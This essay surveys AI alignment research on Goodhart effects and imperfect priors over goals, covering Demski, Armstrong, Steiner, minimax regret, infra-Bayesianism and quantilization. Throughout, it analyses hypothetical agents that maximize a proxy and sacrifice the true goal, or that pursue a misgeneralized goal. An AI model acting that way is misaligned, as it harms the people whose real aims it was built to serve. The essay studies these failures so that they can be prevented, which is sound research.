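Abram Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning eliminates at least the regressional Goodhart effect, the kind that comes from noise. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he withdraws that claim because he doubts that anyone can give a real agent a correct prior.

It is unclear what it means for a prior over goals to be "correct". If a machine picked the true goal at random, with probabilities the agent knew, the agent's prior would be objectively correct. A prior could also match the designers' beliefs exactly, and maximizing the average would then be right by their standards. Demski doubts that people's beliefs are this precise, or that a program would reproduce them if they were. In practice, designers have to hope that their prior is good enough.

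Designers might spread the prior widely so that no plausible goal gets too little probability, but this does not guarantee that the agent will be cautious. With the symmetric uncertainty described in *All I know is Goodhart*, the agent maximizes its proxy however broad the prior is.

### An agent smaller than its world

Demski doubts that a correct specification can be had, mainly because an agent is a small part of the world it has to model. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The agent has to leave things out, so the exact truth about the world is not among its hypotheses.

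A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at each map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map drawn in advance can be right.

Some guarantees survive without realizability. If a hypothesis h has a prior of π(h), then for any series of observations,

P(observations) ≥ π(h) · P(observations | h).

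The left-hand side is the probability that the learner assigns to the whole series. If we measure total prediction error by the negative logarithm of this probability, the learner's error exceeds h's by at most ln(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a hundred, this bound is 4.6, or an average of 0.0046 a day over a thousand days. The learner therefore predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, even if every hypothesis is false.

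There is no similar guarantee for the learner's actions. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. The known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that its environment is one of these. AIXI also needs more computing power than any of the environments it considers, so it is a poor model of an agent inside the world.

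The size argument shows that agents with incomplete models have no guarantee of choosing well, not that they usually choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant themselves remark that mathematicians seem to cope well with uncertainty about unproved statements, even though nobody knows all the consequences of their own beliefs.

### Defining the goal so that it is on the list

Armstrong agrees that the Bayesian argument needs realizability. In a comment on Demski's post, he proposes to guarantee it by definition. The designers would choose a procedure that turns observations of people into a goal, and define the true goal as whatever the procedure produces. If the candidate set includes every goal the procedure could produce, it must include the true goal.

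For example, the head teacher could define the true goal as the weights that a panel of parents would give to twenty named aims after a year of discussion. She doesn't know what they would decide, but she can describe every decision they could reach. Her list then includes the true goal, as maximin's guarantee requires.

This makes the choice of procedure more important. A different panel, or the same panel with different rules, might produce different weights, and parents might dislike the results of both. Armstrong calls the rules that connect observations with goals "normative assumptions". The school is guaranteed to do well by the panel's standard, but the definition doesn't establish whether people should accept that standard.

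Armstrong also replies to the point about the agent's size. He argues that the designers don't need to foresee every problem as long as they define something that would recognize a problem when it came up. The panel doesn't have to predict every way a timetable could harm pupils if it can meet again when pupils start falling ill. This helps only if the harm becomes visible while it can still be reversed.

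Demski replied that he still expected methods that do not assume realizability to produce a more robust procedure. Such methods could work without an enormous candidate set, which designers may be unable to provide. They would also fit better with the fact that people do not quite have utility functions. He added that he had not fully absorbed Armstrong's idea and might change his mind.

### An average of imperfect goals

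Another of Demski's objections applies to agents of any size. He asks why an average of slightly wrong goals would be safe to optimize if a single slightly wrong goal is not, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the true goal and so withstand more optimization, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

Averaging repeated trials would reduce how much the head teacher's best result overstates the winner's value. With 100 programmes and an error variance of 1, a single trial of each overstates it by 1.77 on average. Averaging four trials of each programme with independent errors would reduce this to 0.56, but with a million programmes the figure would be about 1.09. Averaging also helps less if the trials have errors in common. If half of the error variance came from a source shared by all trials of the same programme, four trials would reduce the overstatement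 for 100 programmes only to 1.23, and no number of further trials would bring it below 1.02.

A Bayesian can reply that the average does not have to resemble the true goal. With the right weights, it gives the best available estimate of each action's true value, and the estimate for the chosen action is right on average. Demski's argument, which he calls a loose intuition, therefore shows that a defender of averaging needs a reason to trust the weights, beyond the fact that the agent considers several goals, but it cannot show that averaging fails.

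One possible reason is that uncertainty encourages the agent to hedge by looking for actions that do reasonably well under every goal. Demski thinks this incentive is fairly weak. He imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It could make a hybrid that counts as both, but the hybrid might need more metal. If a given amount of metal makes 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 45 hybrids, making only paperclips or only staples has an expected score of 50 and making hybrids scores 45, so the agent gambles on one goal and ignores the other. It would make hybrids only if it could get more than 50 of them from the same metal.

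A commenter on the post argued that mixing proxies helps with at least one kind of Goodhart effect, the causal kind. If one proxy measures something that produces the goal, improving it should also tend to improve the others, since they are all correlated with the goal. A trick that raises one proxy doesn't raise the others. In the school, better teaching should raise both exam results and what pupils remember two years later, while leaked exam papers raise only the exam results. The commenter presented this as a plausible tendency, without proof.

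### A true goal with less than half the weight

Maximizing the weighted average can sacrifice the true goal completely, even when that goal is on the list with a seemingly generous weight. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4, another goal has 0.6, and all scores lie between −1 and 1.

| Action | True goal (weight 0.4) | Other goal (weight 0.6) | Weighted average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
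| X | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Maximizing the average picks X, which has the lowest possible score under the true goal. Maximin picks Y. Minimax regret also picks Y, because Y's largest regret is 0.9 and X's is 1.1.

As Demski explains, weights set the rate at which the agent trades one goal for another, so a weight of 0.4 does not reserve 40 percent of the agent's effort for the true goal. Here, the agent will give up one unit of the true goal for anything more than two thirds of a unit of the other. The true goal would still score −1 if the weight of 0.6 were split evenly among six goals that X satisfies, even though it would then be four times as probable as any of them.

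This example does not contradict the Bayesian theorem. If 0.4 and 0.6 are the correct probabilities, X is worth more on average, because it scores 1 six times out of ten. The example is a problem for designers who don't trust their exact probabilities and hope that giving the true goal substantial weight is enough.

Demski's first estimate is that the true goal needs a weight of more than one half to be sure of any consideration. To see why, call its weight w and suppose that some action scores 1 under the true goal. That action's average is at least w − (1 − w), even if every other goal scores it at −1. Any action that scores −1 under the true goal has an average of at most (1 − w) − w. If w is above one half, the former number is larger, so the agent never chooses an action with the lowest true score. The same reasoning gives a minimum for the action it does choose:

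U\*(â) ≥ 3 − 2/w.

For a weight of 0.6, the minimum is only −0.33, and for 0.8 it is 0.5. These figures assume that all the goals share a common scale. If the other goals ran from −10 to 10, the true goal would need a weight of more than 10/11 to guarantee it any influence.

### Overlap and steep losses

Demski concedes that this is a worst case. Goals are plausible because they agree with human intuitions or predict human behaviour, so they should have a lot in common with the true goal. He suggests that someone could define this overlap formally and work out how much is necessary.

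In a simple version, each wrong goal is partly made up of the true one:

wrong goal = c · U\* + (1 − c) · (something else between −1 and 1).

In the table's case, the total weight on U\* is then 0.4 + 0.6c, which exceeds one half when c is above one sixth. If c is one half, the total is 0.7 and the true score can't fall below 0.14. But the overlap must hold for every action the agent might take, and past data can show agreement only on familiar actions.

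Armstrong replies that the weights argument assumes the true goal rises roughly in proportion to resources. He thinks human values are fragile, meaning that losing one key feature destroys most of the value, and that designers should tell the agent so. If X scored −10 instead of −1 under the true goal because it destroyed something essential, its average would be −3.4 and the agent would choose Y. The agent would also choose Y if X had any other score below −1.25 under the true goal.

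The agent doesn't know which goal is true, so every candidate has to include the steep losses. Armstrong suggests making each candidate close to the minimum of a set of features, like the minimum over 105 variables in his budget example. The agent then avoids pushing any feature that might matter down to a very low level.

Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but was not sure he wanted one about resources. He preferred to start from how the agent learns its hypotheses. All the surviving candidates generalize from the same data, so it should be somewhat hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. He admitted that this did not seem to help quite enough.

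In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong later examined which mistakes his approach can tolerate. He sorts features into those that are valuable and can be traded against each other, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous if they fall below zero. Being wrong about how many of the listed features matter tends to do little harm, because it only rescales parts of the agent's goal. Putting a feature in the wrong category can be disastrous. For example, an agent that treats something necessary as merely valuable may trade all of it away for something else.

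The designers also need the list of features. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong concedes that producing it is a challenge, and that designers may suspect a feature matters without knowing whether people want more or less of it. He suggests programs that examine human minds for further features, but does not claim to know how to build them. His reply shows how a well-informed prior prevents the sacrifice in the table, but not that designers will have the information they need for such a prior.

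### Asking questions, and being outvoted

In the discussion below Demski's post, another commenter argued that an uncertain agent would not gamble in this way, because it would first ask people what they wanted. In the table's example, the agent expects 0.2 if it acts at once. If it could learn which goal was true, it would choose Y in 40 percent of cases and X in the rest, for an average of 0.64. Learning the true goal before acting is therefore worth up to 0.44 to the agent.

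Demski accepted that such an agent would investigate, but an agent that cares about results won't use all its resources to study ever finer details of human preferences. It may also be unable to get evidence that distinguishes some of the remaining goals. When it stops investigating, it has to act on the probabilities it has left, and it chooses X.

The same commenter suggested that the true goal doesn't need to be on the list, as long as each plan it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one listed goal. This resembles the floor condition for maximin, under which one low score is enough to lower an action's floor. Under an average, however, a very low score from one goal counts only in proportion to that goal's weight, and higher scores from the other goals can offset it.

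Demski expects this to happen more often as optimization becomes stronger. The candidates mostly agree about familiar plans, because people have given feedback on them. They disagree more about unfamiliar plans, and there are many more of those. An agent searching for a very high average score is therefore likely to find it among unfamiliar plans that score well under most candidates and very badly under a few. This is an argument that failure is likely, which is a stronger claim than that no guarantee exists. It depends on assumptions about what highly optimized plans look like, and Demski doubts that anyone can make convenient assumptions about them.

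Demski also points out that an agent need not sacrifice a goal. Instead of adding the scores, it could raise each to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If one goal scores zero, the product is zero. The scores can't be negative, so suppose we add 1 to every score in the table. X's product is then 0^0.4 · 2^0.6 = 0 and Y's is 1.1, so the agent chooses Y. But if we add 11 instead of 1, X's product is slightly higher, at about 11.16 against 11.1. As with maximin, somebody has to decide where each goal's zero point is. He mentions the product only as an illustration and expects it to have problems of its own.

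### Estimates that stay wrong

Demski thinks calibration is what matters for the regressional Goodhart effect. A calibrated learner eventually detects and corrects estimates that are regularly too high. Bayesian learning guarantees this only under extra assumptions such as realizability. Without them, a learner can detect that its estimates are too high, update on every observation, and still keep overestimating.

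Demski gives the example of options with an estimated value above 0.99 that turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates to 0.5 and would then prefer options with an estimate such as 0.989. A Bayesian learner may be unable to do this, because the correction is a rule about its own estimates and perhaps none of its hypotheses about the world implies that rule.

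The other commenter asked why overestimates matter if the highest-scoring option is still the best one. Demski agreed that a correction at the last step changes nothing if it leaves the options in the same order. But estimates also affect earlier decisions. Suppose the head teacher has a programme worth 1 and can pay 3 for access to a catalogue of new ones. If she thinks the best new programme is worth 5, she expects to end up with 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than 1. If it is actually worth 2, she ends up with 2 − 3 = −1.

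Calibration comes from experience, so it gives little protection in extreme cases, which the learner has rarely or never seen. It also requires the learner to find out how its choices turned out. The *AISC team report* points out that designers may have no reliable way to update an agent's beliefs about values once the agent is in use.

Demski notes that one of Armstrong's own examples has something in common with calibration. A robot has to cross a room without crushing anything people care about. People tell it that they value one in twelve of the objects, then raise this to one in nine and finally to one in six, but the true figure is one in three. The robot notices that they keep underestimating and goes straight to one in three. It can do this because it treats the proportion as uncertain. If its designers were certain that some kind of object had no value, and did not allow for error,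 the robot would have nothing to adjust.

### The prior as another proxy

Since designers can't write down the ideal prior, the agent has to use an estimate of it. The *AISC team report* argues that this recreates the original problem. The agent should maximize m(a), the average true value of action a under the ideal beliefs, but it can only calculate and maximize m̂(a), the average under its estimated beliefs. This makes m̂ a proxy for m, and optimizing it can produce a Goodhart effect.

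Adding a probability distribution over the ways the estimated beliefs might be wrong creates another proxy, because the designers would have to estimate that distribution too, and so on without end. The report's team suspects that these further levels do not help. The estimated beliefs were already supposed to contain everything the agent knew, so if another level improves them, the agent must have calculated them poorly.

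The team still hopes that Bayesian reasoning reduces the effect, because m̂ may be closer to m than the original proxy was. This happens with the hundred programmes. A head teacher who wrongly assumes an error variance of 0.25 overstates the winner's value by 1.06, compared with 1.77 if she made no correction, so she still removes about 40 percent of the disappointment.

A wrong prior can also be worse than none. Suppose programme A had a reliable trial with a result of 3, and programme B had an unreliable one with a result of 2. With error variances of 0.25 and 4, their correct posterior means are 2.4 and 0.4. If the head teacher swaps the two error variances, she calculates 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, and chooses B. Someone who just compared the raw results would have chosen A.

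The team also simulated safe actions, for which the proxy was close to the true value, and unsafe actions, for which the two were almost unrelated. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could avoid them. When the agent had only an estimate with errors of the same kind, the unsafe actions again produced a Goodhart effect at the highest scores. A mistaken belief can therefore bring the effect back, but this constructed example doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

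### Plans that look good to the prior

Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a prior can be trusted to anticipate the problems with a plan that an optimizer selected for looking good to that same prior. They are sure that human judgment could not be. If they are right, an agent whose judgments perfectly matched a person's would still have the problem. A head teacher can probably rely on her opinion of the best of ten proposals, but she has much less reason to rely on it if a machine has searched a billion proposals for the one that would impress her most.

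A correct prior would pass this test, since the theorem holds however hard the agent searches. There is reason to expect trouble if the prior is only approximately correct, because the search favours whatever the prior overrates. The amount of trouble depends on the size of the prior's errors among the plans that the search can reach.

The commenter who debated with Demski suggested that an agent with an unusual plan should try to invent a new hypothesis that fits all the data and under which the plan would be a disaster. If the head teacher did this for the twelve-hour school day, she might well think of the pupils' health. The commenter argued that an agent that fails to find such a hypothesis when it is true is probably not very intelligent. Searching this way could reduce the danger considerably, but it goes beyond Bayes' rule, which only moves probability between hypotheses already on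 the list.

The problem is harder if somebody else responds to the agent's choice. A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* described a vehicle that has to cross ground an opponent has mined. Suppose there are two roads and one mine. If the driver always takes the road that seems safer, an opponent who can predict this will mine that road. A driver who tosses a coin keeps the risk at one half wherever the mine is. Planning for the worst case is reasonable here because the opponent chooses it deliberately.

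Demski likewise thinks defeating the adversarial Goodhart effect seems to require randomization, as in quantilization, which picks at random from the better actions in a trusted set. He accepts that Bayesians can use game theory, but objects that the simple advice to average over goals leaves game theory out.

### Do approximate priors work in practice?

Problems with priors affect all Bayesian methods, yet people often use these methods successfully. One defence is therefore that clever examples of failure prove little about ordinary cases. The product experiments of Mudd and colleagues support this defence, because using an estimated prior brought their results closer to those of repeat studies.

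A more cautious version of the defence is to choose a prior conservative enough that one can prove a limit on the Goodhart effect under realistic conditions, and then find an algorithm fast enough to use. Some work on artificial agents already accounts for uncertainty about the environment to avoid traps that the agent could not recover from.

These successes show that an incorrect prior need not lead to failure, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that optimizes hard for uncertain human goals. Mudd and colleagues could measure the outcome again and compare, and the experiments were similar to earlier ones. The *AISC team report* notes that the best actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. There, the agent depends heavily on a part of its prior that nobody has checked.

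### Whether there is a true goal at all

All of these arguments assume that a true goal exists, even if no one has listed it. Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series "Reducing Goodhart". He argues that people are physical systems, and that to say what a person wants, one must first choose a way of modelling her. Several models may fit all the facts about her and still imply different goals.

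Suppose parents say in a survey that they want less homework, but buy extra workbooks for their children. In one model, the purchases show what the parents want and the survey answers are politeness. In another, the survey gives their considered view and the purchases come from anxiety. More surveys and receipts may not settle which model is right. Steiner thinks there may be no right answer, and that both can be acceptable models of the same people.

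If Steiner is right, there is no true goal to be uncertain about. The U\* that the Bayesian theorem and maximin's guarantee refer to would not exist, and a prior over goals could not be correct or incorrect. Demski also raises the possibility that there is no true utility function, and says it is then unclear how to even ask how well an agent does.

Steiner instead compares inferred goals only with one another. He calls this "Relative Goodhart", in contrast to "Absolute Goodhart", which measures everything against one set of true values. On this view, an agent behaves badly if it models people in ways they would object to, settles disagreements between models in ways they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. This approach relies heavily on people's preferences about how others should interpret them. Steiner accepts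 that this is circular and does not think it needs a deeper justification.

On this view, a candidate set could still be useful as a list of acceptable interpretations. Maximin over that list would be one way to settle disagreements between interpretations, but by Steiner's standard it would be a good way only if people approved of it.

One objection to Steiner is that his argument shows only that a person's true goal is hard to infer, not that she doesn't have one. He puts the burden on anyone with a favourite method for detecting true values to say how it models people, why that is a good way to model them, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives.

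Another reply is that the Goodhart problem does not depend on true goals existing. If optimizing a proxy is dangerous even when there is a definite goal, it is unlikely to be safer when there is none. Steiner agrees that the familiar picture works for easy cases. He says most everyday examples of Goodhart effects involve people who were wrong about what would happen when someone optimized the proxy. For example, parents who find that their children have memorized a leaked exam paper can tell that something has gone wrong without a theory of their own true values.

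Steiner shares much of Armstrong's view and credits him with the ideas that human preferences are underdefined and that people may simply choose a way of completing them that seems good. Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function that an agent can maximize, while Steiner is more interested in how an agent could learn the whole structure of the models. Steiner also lists basic unsolved problems, such as how to find anything resembling a person with goals inside a large model of the world.

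He also wants agents to be conservative about leaving familiar conditions, where different models of people's preferences mostly agree. A commenter objected that this may not always be possible, because the future will differ from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technology, and sometimes every option will be unfamiliar.

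## Wider sets and methods that do not need the true goal to be listed

A decision maker who fears that the true goal is missing can list more goals. Adding enough goals guarantees that U\* is on the list, but maximin then gives no reason to choose one option over another.

Suppose every true value lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate set contains every function from actions to numbers in that range. U\* is then in the set. But for any action a, the set also contains a function that scores a at 0, so

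floor(a) = 0 for every action a,

and maximin can't choose between them. Randomizing doesn't help, because one function in the set scores every action at 0.

Evidence about some actions doesn't raise the floors of the others. Suppose trials show that exam drill is worth 0.2 and the mixed timetable 0.4. The head teacher can discard every function that gives them other values, but the remaining functions still give the twelve-hour day every value from 0 to 1. Its floor is still 0, so maximin picks the mixed timetable even if the twelve-hour day's true value is 1.

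Minimax regret does little better with the full set. For any action, some function in the set assigns that action 0 and another action 1, so every action has a largest regret of 1. If the head teacher may randomize, her best policy is to pick each of n timetables with equal probability, which lowers the largest regret to 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 with a hundred timetables.

A much smaller set can also rule out any change. Suppose the head teacher scores each action relative to doing nothing, so that dᵢ(a) = Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(nothing). If the set contains the negative of each of its members, then

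floor(a) = minᵢ min(dᵢ(a), −dᵢ(a)) = −maxᵢ |dᵢ(a)| ≤ 0.

Doing nothing scores 0 in the worst case. No action does better, and any action that makes a difference under even one goal does worse. Designers could end up with such a list if they know which features matter but not whether people want more or less of each.

A useful set must therefore exclude some goals, and the guarantee is only as good as the reason for excluding them. One way to widen a set without losing all guidance is to penalize distance from the listed models. Another is to stay within a reference policy's familiar behaviour. Other methods replace the list of goals with assumptions about situations, facts or trusted behaviour.

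### Ranges instead of lists

Designers who can't name the right reward function may still be able to give a range for each reward. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier took this approach in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their program finds the policy that minimizes the maximum regret over all reward functions within those ranges. If the true reward function is within the ranges, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than its maximum regret.

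This guarantee still requires the true goal U\* to be in the set, but a close candidate limits the harm if U\* is missing. If some candidate is within ε of U\* at every action, the true regret is at most δ + 2ε, because its scores for the best action and the chosen action can each be off by up to ε.

The program narrows the ranges by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5. In early experiments on random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing the questions. One always asked about the widest range, while the other favoured rewards that the current policy, or the policy that would beat it by most, was likely to collect often.

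The selective method reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved that the policy was optimal. The ranges still had 68 percent of their original total length. Asking about the widest ranges cut the total length to 16 percent, but regret fell more slowly. The selective method also did better with minimax regret than with maximin, even measured by worst-case value, except at the very start.

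In a second task, the program divided computing resources between two servers. There were 900 unknown rewards, and regret was close to zero after 200 questions. The program asked about 12 percent of the rewards with minimax regret and 68 percent with maximin. A decision maker may therefore need to know only a small part of the true goal to choose well. But all the answers in these experiments were truthful, and the true rewards always lay within the ranges.

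### Regret over situations

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its designers have given it the right reward. This happens if a proxy leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in nearly all training situations. An agent that learns to pursue the proxy will look successful until it reaches a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour. This failure is known as *goal misgeneralization*.

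Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average, so training may well stop with that behavior in place. If the cheese is nearly always elsewhere after training, the mouse will nearly always fail.

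A possible remedy is to use minimax regret and take the worst case over mazes instead of goals. An adversary chooses the training mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

The guarantee holds because the mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a largest regret of 0. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so in any mixture of mazes the mouse might later face. For ordinary training, by contrast, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some policy fully pursues the proxy and still counts as good enough if the share of training mazes that separate the two goals is no more than the tolerated error in average reward.

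The experiments testing this used three small maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training mazes, so a mouse could learn to collect far more keys than it needed. The share of training mazes that separated the proxy from the true goal ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs in which none or all of them did.

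Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until that share reached about 10 percent in the corner and key games and about 1 percent in the dish game. Regret-based training needed fewer such mazes. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent. The most advanced, ACCEL, keeps mazes with high regret and edits them to make similar ones. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible score in each maze exactly, it worked well in all three games at every share above zero.

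Outside such games, the best possible score is usually unknown. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game when it estimated that score from the highest score the mouse had achieved so far. The mouse was unlikely to reach a high score by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates were too low and the adversary passed over those mazes.

Mice trained with maximin didn't learn to perform well in any kind of maze. An adversary that looks for the lowest score picks mazes with walls all around the cheese, where every policy scores 0 and the mouse learns nothing. In most runs of the corner game, such mazes made up about 80 percent of the adversary's stock, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training mazes with the cheese in the corner. Minimax regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has a regret of 0.

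This approach needs no list of possible goals, but it assumes that training can reach situations that separate the true goal from the proxy, and that the reward is correct in those situations. When none of the original training mazes separated the two, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that designers may specify rewards wrongly in these unusual situations.

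### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* uses hypotheses that can be true without being complete. For example, the head teacher may believe that a reading programme's gains in exam skills and lasting understanding will add up to 6, but have no idea how the total will be split. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and an action's value under it is the lowest average reward across the set. If exam skills count double in the head teacher's reward, the programme is worth 6 in the worst case, when all the gain is in understanding.

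Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, apply this idea to repeated choices. In each round, the learner picks an action, and the environment then produces an outcome from any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. It can pick a different distribution every time, and can even respond to what the learner has done before. Over T rounds, regret is

T · (highest worst-case value under the true hypothesis) − (total reward the learner collects on average).

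The set must still contain a true description, but that description can be partial. Several partial descriptions can be true at once, and a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. Widening the set therefore does less harm than it does under maximin over goals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner adds the hypothesis that anything at all may happen. If every action could then earn 0, this hypothesis guarantees only a reward of 0, so adding it cannot weaken what the others guarantee.

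For several kinds of problem, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round. But their method may take impractically long to compute.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a fast method for a special case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The learner works as follows:

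1. It keeps a record of the average outcomes it has seen. From this it calculates a penalty p(x, y), which is small if action x with outcome y resembles the record and large if it does not.
2. It picks the action x with the highest value of min over y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)], where r is the reward.
3. It repeats that action until the number of repetitions times the penalty for their average outcome reaches 1. It then adds that average to the record and returns to step 2.

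The record needs only about log T additions. Each stretch between additions contributes at most about λ to the regret, plus about 1/λ per round. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, total regret is therefore about λ log T + T/λ, which grows roughly as √T when λ = √T.

The penalty makes unfamiliar bad outcomes count for less, so the learner is optimistic about what it has not tried. This is reasonable if it can recover from any mistake, but the bound limits only the total over many rounds, so a single early round can still be very bad.

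Fairly small extensions of this special case are NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists for them unless a widely held conjecture is false. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways of dividing a fixed total. Calculating the best action is then hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis.

Kosoy and Pathak also explain why an agent may need incomplete hypotheses when it deals with others like itself. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy is on some list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If Alice follows that strategy, Bob's assumption is false.

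Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple agent of this type on a two-armed gambling machine, where one arm paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In some worlds, the better-paying arm was a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over "trap" and "no trap", while the ordinary Bayesian agents assigned each a probability.

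| Worlds with a trap | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its caution hurt its performance badly. The figures are consistent with the typical infra-Bayesian agent choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. Its hypotheses included both possibilities throughout, so the experiment tested protection against wrong probabilities, not against a missing hypothesis.

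None of this work treats the goal itself as unknown. In Appel and Kosoy's framework and in Kosoy and Pathak's, the learner knows how to calculate its reward from its action and the outcome it observes. If that reward leaves out pupils' health, the worst-case calculation leaves it out too.

### Sampling from trusted behaviour

*Quantilization* limits how hard an agent optimizes instead of describing what it might get wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

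The designers choose a trusted distribution P over actions, such as the timetables that experienced teachers tend to write. They rank the actions by a proxy, such as exam scores, and pick a fraction q. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, the head teacher would draw at random from the top 1 percent of ordinary timetables.

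Let Q(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a. Actions above the cut-off have probability P(a)/q, and those below it have probability 0. The formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* divides the remaining probability among actions exactly at the cut-off in proportion to P. So Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q, and for any cost function c that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a)c(a).

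The agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, so it could be the harm to pupils' health or something that nobody has thought of. The bound does require the cost to be non-negative, because otherwise the agent might drop exactly those actions whose negative costs kept the average low.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If ordinary timetables cause some serious harm one time in 100,000, the agent causes it at most one time in 1,000. If they cause it one time in 100, the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

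The text generator that gives good, fair and poor answers illustrates the effect of lowering q. Its default behaviour is the trusted distribution, and the proxy ranks the rare poor answer first.

| q | Share of poor answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.40 |

The share of poor answers equals the limit of 0.02/q until it reaches 100 percent. A moderate q improves on the default, but q = 0.01 gives the same result as maximizing the proxy. (Keeping the best of n random draws has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, since n draws can make an action at most n times as likely to appear.)

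Quantilization is also a form of maximin over an infinite set of goals. Suppose that the true goal is the proxy minus some non-negative cost, and that this cost averages at most C under the trusted distribution. The worst cost function puts everything on the action whose probability a policy π has raised the most, so the policy's floor is

floor(π) = (average proxy score) − C · max over a of [π(a)/P(a)].

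When that ratio is limited to 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score. *when to use quantilization* credits Kosoy with the argument that the quantilizer therefore achieves the best possible lower bound in this setting. For the text generator, the proxy overrates only the poor answer, by 0.24, so C is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. The lower bound is then highest at q = 0.51, where the average true value is 0.88.

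The assumption that the true goal is in the set has been replaced by an assumption about C, the average hidden cost of trusted behaviour. *When to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but should not leave out the mistakes she often makes. Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple. But they also ask where trusted distributions would come from.

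Choosing q is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

Repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.01, it may make one particular series of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A harm that only the whole series causes could then go from negligibly likely to certain. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to series of decisions. It generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes a form of independence between costs, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

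The loss of performance may be the main obstacle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such methods restrict all of an agent's planning, and does not expect the benefits to justify the drawbacks. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, which need not hurt its performance over short periods. An AI system needs a small q to find something much better than ordinary practice, but the guarantee is weakest when q is small.

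### Keeping other goals within reach

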